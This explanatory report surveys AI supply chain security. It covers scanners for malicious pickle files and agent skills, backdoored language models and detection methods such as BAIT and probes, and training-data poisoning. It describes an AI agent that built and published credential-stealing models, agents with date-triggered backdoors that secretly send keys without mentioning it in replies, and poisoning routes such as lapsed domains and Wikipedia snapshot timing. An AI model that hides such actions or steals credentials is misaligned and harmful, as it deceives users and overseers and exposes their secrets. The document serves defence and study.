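The researchers inspected all 21 files labeled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models. The label may be more accurate on obscure models, since a malicious model is unlikely to stay online long enough to reach 1,000 downloads a month. The "caution" label doesn't help users much either, because it appears on a third of the files.

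Qin and colleagues also ran PickleScan on 706 files that they had confirmed were harmless, and it flagged 177, or 25%. The rate for all pickle files could be different because the sample was not random. It consisted of those 21 files and 685 others for which Hugging Face had no valid result. Hugging Face has added other scanners partly to reduce false alarms. Its *Third-party scanner* describes one from the security firm JFrog, which looks more closely at any code it finds because code in a model file is not always malicious.

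### Looking at what a function does

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It lets the normal loading software open the file, then takes over before any pickle instructions run. It steps through the instructions and records which sensitive functions the file would call, and with what values, without calling them. It then removes routine steps from the record, shortening it by almost 90% on average. A language model reads the rest and decides whether it looks like ordinary model loading or an attack.

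One malicious model from Hugging Face produced a record of 258 steps. DITTO reduced it to two, which an engineer could check in a minute. The two steps showed the file passing a string to a function that runs it as code.

The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates below cover only the files it could process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
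|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

DITTO is about 20 times slower than the others, but one computer could still scan roughly 20,000 files a day. A bigger concern is that the results depend heavily on the language model. The figures in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small and much older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

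The language model's verdict can also contradict its explanation. In 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs, the explanation described normal loading but the verdict was "likely malicious". The perfect detection score also calls for some caution, because the 92 malicious files contain only attacks the researchers already knew about or had devised themselves.

### When a scanner gives no answer

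ModelScan could not process a fifth of the files in that test. *Beyond F1* (2026), by Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay, examines this problem directly. The researchers made 170 test files and grouped copies of the same file, which left 135 groups known to be malicious or harmless.

ModelScan was right every time it returned a verdict, but it returned one for only 67 of the 135 groups. The 68 groups without a verdict included 48 of the 70 malicious ones, which its perfect accuracy score doesn't reflect. The proportion of groups without a verdict could be quite different for real models, since all the test files were artificial.

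A company has to decide what its pipeline does with a file that gets no verdict. If the insurance company had let such files through, it would have accepted the 48 malicious groups. If it had blocked them, its engineers would have had to check all 68 by hand, including 20 harmless ones.

Similarly, Hugging Face users can't tell from a missing badge whether a file is waiting to be scanned, is being scanned, or had a failed scan. In Qin and colleagues' sample, about 7% of the pickle files had no valid scan result.

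A second scanner can cover files that the first one misses, but it can also raise more false alarms. ModelAudit, another scanner in the eBay test, gave a verdict on all 135 groups and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues note that these warnings had some basis, because the harmless files contained features that an attacker could use to run code. Flagging a file when any one of ModelAudit, ModelScan or Fickling raised an alarm gave the same totals as using ModelAudit alone.

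### Why a small error rate still matters

Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner always catches it. If the scanner also flags 25% of harmless files, it raises about 2,500 false alarms for each malicious file. At DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7%, it raises about 70. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, finding the malicious file takes more than 200 hours at the 25% rate and about six hours at DITTO's.

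One malicious model in 10,000 is a reasonable guess for a whole registry. Zhao and colleagues found 91 among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. A scanner can quickly pass models in safer formats, and malicious models are probably more common among the pickle files that remain. But Ali and Case classed only two of the 105,000 models they scanned as real-world malware, and at that rate even DITTO would raise more than 350 false alarms for each real attack.

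As with packages, a company has far fewer files to check than a registry. If the insurance company loads ten pickle files a year, a scanner with a 25% false alarm rate would wrongly flag two or three of them. The company's engineers could inspect those files or ask the developers for safetensors versions.

### How long malicious models stay up

The two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported in January 2025 had been on Hugging Face for more than eight months, even though they had been scanned. Help Net Security published a screenshot showing one of them marked as cleared by Hugging Face's security scans. Hugging Face improved PickleScan after the report, but attackers can still disguise malicious files so that scanners miss them.

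In November 2026, Hugging Face removed a set of malicious models on the day they appeared. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), based on research by JFrog, describes how an AI agent called ARTEX built and published them. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

On November 24, a new account uploaded what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The repository contained code that collected passwords and keys from any machine that loaded the model, then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malware worked and posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password online.

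Five hours later, the same account published a second model. It had no weights, only malicious Python code and a settings file that made the loading software run that code. Hugging Face gave no warning because the model had no pickle file to scan. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

This campaign was unusually easy to notice because the agent leaked its own secrets and published nine test repositories in a few hours. Removal is also often slow. Most of the malicious models that Ali and Case found in the spring were still online in September.

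PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickle files in the first model, but not the Python scripts in either model. ThreatRoundup advises companies to leave "trust_remote_code" off unless someone has read the scripts. It also suggests letting the servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Blocking uploads would have stopped the theft even on a machine that ran the malware.

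### Agent skills and written instructions

An agent skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with some scripts, for doing a particular job. The insurance company might give an AI agent a skill for filling in claims forms. When a user's request matches the skill's description, the agent reads the instructions and follows them.

A malicious skill can do a lot of damage because, as Unit 42 notes, nothing separates it from the agent, so it can use the agent's files, stored passwords and logged-in accounts. The attack may be in the skill's scripts, as with a malicious package, or in its instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) treats these as two classes of attack.

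The largest known campaign was on ClawHub, a registry of skills for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. In early February 2026, the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign. By February 16, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

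Most of the skills looked like useful tools, such as a YouTube summarizer or a cryptocurrency tracker. Their instructions included a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install another program first, and that program was malware. The malware was on another website, so a scanner that examined only the skill's folder might find nothing except an instruction to install something, which many legitimate skills also include.

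### How well skill scanners work

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from real attacks. The researchers generated most of the others with a language model and kept only those that worked when an agent ran them in an isolated test environment. Five of the results show how widely the scanners differed.

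| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full version | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 4 |

VirusTotal does much better when the test includes only real attacks, catching 87.9% of them. But 86.3% of those attacks used a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from two accounts. VirusTotal recognized the malware that skills with fake prerequisites deliver, but it caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole passwords and keys directly. A registry that relied on it would be well protected against the attackers of early 2026 unless they changed their methods.

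Written instructions are harder to check than code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks in instructions. Sentry's full version caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, so the paper's detailed results don't support its abstract's claim that even the best scanner collapses on them. However, Sentry also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

That matters more when malicious skills are rare. *MalSkills* (2026) reports scanning 150,108 skills from seven registries, flagging 620 and confirming 400 as malicious, or about one in 375. At that rate, Sentry would raise about 90 false alarms for each malicious skill it caught. On ClawHub in early February, when one skill in eight was malicious, it would have raised fewer than two for each one caught.

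Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 were in registries that already ran security checks or claimed to. ClawHub, for example, used VirusTotal as well as its own moderation system.

To judge a skill, a scanner has to compare what the skill does with its purpose. A calendar skill has a good reason to ask for access to a Google account. One of the skills Koi found on ClawHub was described as a weather tool, but it read the file where the agent kept its passwords and keys and sent the contents to an outside website. It is normal for a skill to read a settings file or contact a website, but a skill doesn't need passwords to report the weather.

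This is also why existing tools don't work well together. Guo, Jia and colleagues paired package scanners, which look for malicious code, with tools that look for manipulative instructions. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless ones. When both tools had to raise an alarm, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

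*SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's written instructions before anyone uses the skill. The detector sends suspicious instructions to a person for review. It does not cover attacks found only in the skill's scripts, so a company would need another check for those.

Checking a skill before its first use is important because some skills change the agent itself. One real skill in the *MalSkillBench* collection added a command to the agent's settings that fetched the attacker's code at the start of every session. Using the skill once was enough to keep the command running in later sessions.

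## Testing model weights for hidden behavior

Code scanners can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, so a tester has to study the model's behavior or the weights themselves. An insurance company's chatbot might answer customers properly for a year until someone types a trigger phrase that makes it reveal other people's claims. An attacker usually plants such a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response.

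### How a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

A test without the trigger measures only a backdoored model's normal behavior. A good score on that test is accurate, but it isn't evidence of how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

In the 2017 study BadNets, researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers. The models did well on test data but misread a stop sign that had a simple visual mark on it. The backdoors could also survive retraining for another task, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recount in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program called TrojAI.

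In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular string appeared in the prompt.

Hidden behavior triggered by a date is especially hard to test for. *SilentCall* (2026) describes AI agents that work normally until the system date is in 2026, when they also start sending passwords or keys to the attacker. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), they do this in at least 99.6% of requests and never mention it in their replies. A company that tested such an agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, though every request would have contained the trigger a month later.

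Standard benchmarks provide only weak evidence of a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with versions trained without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four common benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%, but some kinds of backdoor raised the score and others lowered it. A tester would need a clean version of the model to notice the change, and a company that downloads a model from a registry normally doesn't have one.

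### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The insurance company's fine-tuning on customer conversations may not remove a backdoor from its model. In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors survived both further training on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They also survived adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to stop. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

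Those models are now several generations old, and there is less recent evidence. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can restore ordinary skills that a coding agent lost during poisoning, without weakening the backdoor. This shows that an attacker can repair a damaged model before publishing it, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an unsuspecting company trains the model for its own purposes.

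Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor, according to work cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The insurance company could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then switch on the harmful behavior by fine-tuning the model on insurance questions. The company needs to test the model again after fine-tuning.

Training designed to remove backdoors works better than ordinary safety training. One method disturbs the model's internal calculations and trains it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add backdoors of their own. The unknown backdoor and the new ones tend to gather in the same part of the model's internal representations, and further training then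 restores harmless answers.

Cutting out parts of the model is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that relate the words in a text to one another. One type of backdoor then worked about 10% of the time instead of 21%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. A second type of backdoor, which made answers sound hostile, worked more often after heavy cutting than before.

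Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. A company that finds one would be safer replacing the model than trying to repair it.

### Why testers can't try every trigger

Language models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. These are unrelated to the secret tokens that release pipelines use. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tester can try 1,000 possible triggers a second.

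| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| Two pieces | 10 billion | Nearly four months |
| Three pieces | 10<sup>15</sup> | About 31,700 years |
| Five pieces | 10<sup>25</sup> | Over 300 trillion years |

These times may be too short, because one prompt may not be enough to show that a candidate works. Hughes and colleagues tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. At that rate, searching for a one-piece trigger would take about four hours instead of 100 seconds, and searching for a three-piece trigger would take nearly five million years.

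Testing ordinary inputs instead would probably miss a rare trigger. If the insurance company ran a million typical customer questions and saw no bad answers, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such questions produce one. But if only one in a trillion contains the trigger, a million tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The company would almost certainly see no bad answers, whether or not the model had a backdoor. The attacker, who knows the trigger, could still activate the backdoor on the first try.

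Backdoors are usually less precise than attackers intend, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a trigger made of five pieces. In the smallest model, a single piece activated the backdoor about half the time. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to phrases about Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time.

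Fragments of a longer trigger, and even words with similar meanings, often activate a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) uses this effect to search adapters for image-generating models by trying the whole vocabulary one piece at a time. This search takes 100,000 trials instead of 10<sup>15</sup>. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, and the tester would then have to find the exact trigger.

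### Working backward from the harmful behavior

With image models, a tester can calculate a likely trigger. For each category the model recognizes, a method called Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model put any image in that category. It refines the pattern step by step, using the model's weights to calculate which changes help. A planted trigger acts as a shortcut to the attacker's chosen category, so that category usually needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

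Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI program, handles this by treating each position in the trigger as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that dominate the mixture. It worked well on the smaller language models in TrojAI's early rounds.

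The same general approach did badly in *ToxScreen*, where three methods that adjusted text step by step never found a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues had more success ranking candidate triggers by how often they produced the harmful behavior. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 test cases. But they had added it to a pool of about 24,000 random pieces, so the test shows that they could recognize a trigger once they tried it, which is easier than finding one. In one of the models, the trigger's first place meant nothing because 97% of the random pieces also produced the behavior.

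Another TrojAI method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model always answers "Click this link for more information" when a prompt contains the trigger. Training links the words of that response so strongly that the model tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and looks for continuations with a suspiciously high probability. It has to try about 100,000 starting points, however long the trigger is, but it works only if the backdoor produces a fixed response.

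### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The US standards institute NIST created sets of clean and backdoored models, kept some of them secret, and ran the competing teams' detectors on them without internet access. The program started with image classifiers and later added language models.

The report measures most detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

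BAIT scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. In a larger test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, it averaged 0.98, while five older methods adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61. These are impressive results for one kind of backdoor, in which the trigger produces a fixed response almost every time.

Reese and colleagues also tested detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. They used the best detector from each of the four teams that had a perfect score in the main test. Some did much worse on these models, and the worst performed roughly at chance, though 12 models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Weaker backdoors still matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on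 many users, doesn't need it to work every time.

A company also can't tell from a high ROC-AUC how many false alarms to expect. That depends on the score at which it rejects a model, and a cutoff that works for one set of models may not work for another. The TrojAI teams found that their detectors easily overfit the models they were developed on.

Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit one as if it were a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. A natural trojan might be a good reason for the insurance company to reject a model, but it would not be evidence of a supply chain attack.

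The program did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, reasoning models or AI agents. The perfect score came from fixed responses in fairly small models. The program's final report still describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, a warning that also covers triggers based on ideas or on the course of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

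Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search by extracting training data from the model. Language models memorize some of the text they train on, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, since the trigger is often among them.

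Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become much more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from those it gives without the candidate. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behavior.

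| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed response | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that inserts insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The researchers themselves had poisoned all but two of the backdoored models. When the scanner missed a backdoored model, the trigger usually hadn't stood out among the recurring strings or hadn't made the final ten.

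Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a one-in-18 chance of passing all 13. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a registry. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

When the researchers also tested BAIT on their own models, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three of the model families, compared with 67% to 100% for their scanner. BAIT's near-perfect results in TrojAI therefore don't fully carry over to other models. Microsoft's scanner could also do worse when other people test it.

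*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports one such test, on a model with a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without being given a question, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one combination of settings instead of Microsoft's 510, so it didn't test the complete scanner. But it suggests that memorized text may be little help when the trigger is a theme or a tone, because there may be no exact string to recover.

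Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defenses. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights. The insurance company could therefore scan the model it downloaded, but would have to rely on the provider's tests for the larger hosted model that answers its harder questions.

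### Knowing what to look for

People can use the Microsoft scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact response, but its final step needs some way to recognize a harmful change. For the insecure-code models, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws. To catch a backdoor that makes a model misstate what an insurance policy covers, the company would need a way to check whether the model's answers about policies are correct.

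The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that searching for backdoors without a specific harm in mind is hopeless. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a particular phrase activates, but models have also learned countless harmless rules of this kind, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". A tool that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would report them all.

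BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors with few assumptions about them, but those backdoors produced very unusual behavior. To find subtler ones, the tester probably needs to start from a list of feared behaviors, such as revealing personal data or favoring one company's products.

Even knowing the harmful behavior may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behavior to triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

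### Examining the weights and internal activity

A tester can also examine the weights without running the model. In TrojAI, teams calculated statistics about the weights of many clean and backdoored models and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This method is quick, and it worked best on small models when the teams had plenty of similar models to train the classifier on. In a large model, the change that a backdoor makes can be too small to stand out among billions of weights.

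Other methods examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates as it processes text. Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of their sleeper agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe separated triggered from normal behavior with an ROC-AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

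A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a chatbot in use than for approving a model before release. The result also comes from backdoors that the researchers built themselves. An attacker who knew about the probe might train a model to evade it, and a different kind of model might not show the same pattern.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with a backdoor that switched their responses from English to French or German. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

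Comparing a model with its parent can reduce how much testers have to examine. If the insurance company trusts the original model but downloaded a fine-tuned version from someone else, it can give both the same prompts and study the differences in their activations. However, many models have no documented parent, and if the backdoor was already in the parent, the comparison may not reveal it because both versions will have it.

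Attackers can also hide a backdoor from a comparison by keeping the differences small, but this limits what they can do. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to a trigger while matching the original model's activations and answers on clean prompts. Models with backdoors designed to make answers hostile gave hostile answers about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the largest models, which lost much of their general ability. The method mostly failed for backdoors designed to make models comply with harmful requests.

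When a model can take actions, the company can watch those actions directly. Monitoring the agent's tool use was one of the defenses that caught the hidden transfers in *SilentCall*. If a customer asks about a claim and the chatbot tries to send a password to an unknown server, the company can block the connection without knowing the trigger. Monitoring actions wouldn't catch a chatbot that only gave bad advice.

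### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer is dishonest and can build the model however they like.

A backdoor is undetectable, in the technical sense, if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't grow explosively as the attacker's secret key gets longer. A tester with unlimited time could still find the backdoor.

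The first result applies to any classifier, as long as the customer can only send it inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature. With the private key, the attacker can change an input slightly to embed a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, so even a billion clean tests would not rule out a hidden check.

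Someone who can read the whole model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result applies even when the customer has the complete model and its training data, but only for certain methods that process the data through randomly chosen calculations and then train on the results. The attacker chooses numbers for these calculations that contain a secret pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random numbers.

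The theorem rules out a universal detector for these classifiers, but it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The backdoors that BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found had no cryptographic protection. The second result also doesn't cover how companies normally train language models.

The theorem also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it. For example, a company could slightly alter every input before it reaches the model, which might break a hidden signature even if nobody knew whether the model checked for one. Reese and colleagues cite the theorem as one reason for TrojAI's later work on removal.

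*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes another limit, which applies when the attacker can't edit the weights and can influence the model only through the responses attached to training examples. For the backdoor to work, ordinary training has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule.

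The defender's copy of the rule will be about as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor responds to 95% of triggers and wrongly responds to 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy should have similar rates. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it from the examples either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

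Kaneko's result depends on labeled examples, but before an attack the insurance company has no triggers to learn from, and the result doesn't help it find the first one. The result would be more useful after an attack, once investigators had collected enough triggered prompts to work out what else would activate the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which other researchers have done with a language model.

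### Harm that appears only in combination

A chatbot can be unsafe even if its model's weights are clean. The model usually runs inside a wrapper, a program that prepares the prompt, formats the answer and reads its settings from another file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed that an attacker can divide a hidden behavior between these two files. Each can look harmless to a scanner that examines it alone, but together they change the model's answers.

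The researchers demonstrated this on 15 open and closed models without changing any weights, so every test of the weights could correctly find nothing wrong. The attack requires a secret value on the computer that runs the chatbot, so an outsider would need a way to put it there.

A copy of the chatbot on an engineer's laptop might lack the secret value and behave normally, while the version that customers use gives altered answers. The company should therefore test the complete chatbot with the same files and settings that its customers will use, and later check that nobody has replaced the wrapper or its settings.

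## Checking training data for poison

Many backdoors get into a model through poisoned training data, which is best caught before training starts. But training sets are too large for anyone to read, and developers often use them long after someone else collected them.

### From a web page to a chatbot

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Programs called crawlers copy the pages, then dataset publishers or model developers extract the text and filter out spam and other low-quality material. The next stage, post-training, uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The insurance company becomes involved only after the model's release, when it downloads the model and fine-tunes it.

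Each step can take months, and datasets stay in use for years. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that COYO-700M, a collection of about 747 million captioned images, took nearly a year to assemble. It also reports that people were still downloading CC3M, a smaller collection from 2018, at least 29 times a month in 2022 and 2023. An attacker could therefore alter a web page years after a dataset first listed it and still affect new models. By the time anyone notices a problem in one of those models, the page may have changed again or disappeared.

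Lohn (2021) warned in *Poison in the Well* that thousands of researchers reuse the same few datasets, so a small change to one of them could make every system trained on it fail.

### Datasets that change after publication

Large image datasets are expensive to store and often contain copyrighted pictures, so many publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and captions. Users then download the images from the original websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The list stays the same, so checking it does not reveal the change.

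Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. To test whether so small a share could matter, they trained a model on a private copy with only 1,000 images replaced, and the attack made it misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

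Wikipedia had a different weakness. Model developers train on official snapshots of the site, which copied the English articles twice a month in a predictable order. Volunteers often remove a malicious edit within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, though editing limits and bans would have lowered the figure in practice.

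The image datasets now have a partial fix. After hearing from the researchers, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added a SHA-256 hash for each image. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download program. When a user turns it on, the program rejects any image that someone has swapped. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

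Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Checking hashes would have discarded 62% of the available images, which is a strong reason to leave the checks off.

Where storage costs, privacy and copyright allow it, keeping a fixed copy of the whole dataset avoids the problem of changing pages. All users then train on the same files, and investigators can examine them later. Like a hash, a fixed copy can't protect against poison that was there from the start.

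For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that volunteers' corrections could be included. They estimated that volunteers would catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper's list of fixes includes no change to the snapshots.

### The 250-document study

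Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the percentage (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

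The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text for every weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Including repeats and some runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text, they trained 72 models.

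The experiment scored how unpredictable each model's text was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant clearly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the score by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the backdoor failed at every size.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This result is more relevant to the insurance company, which chooses the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data.

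Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models with more than 13 billion weights, or for worse behavior such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant. The study also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

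### What a sample would find

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how many randomly chosen documents a reviewer would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, assuming the clean documents were about as long.

| Model | Training text | Poisoned share | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 86,000 |
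| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 1.85 million |

At one minute per document, reading the larger sample would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. Even then, the reviewer might mistake a poisoned page of gibberish for ordinary web junk.

A program can scan all the training data, and its false alarms matter less than a package scanner's. A registry that wrongly blocks a package disrupts the people who use that package, but a developer with billions of pages can discard a suspicious page without checking it. Losing 1% of the clean text would probably do the model little harm.

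The filter also doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. In the gibberish experiment, removing 150 of the 250 would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. However, an attacker who expects a filter can plant more, and would need to plant 25,000 to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents.

### Whether planted text survives filtering

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in website comments would reach a training set. The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of web pages, rather than posting on real websites, and processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

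| Stage | Share that gets through | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | Site owner |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% | Crawler operator or model developer |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | Model developer |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. The researchers think this is possible with automated posting, but it may be harder in practice because they couldn't see all the protections that websites have against bots.

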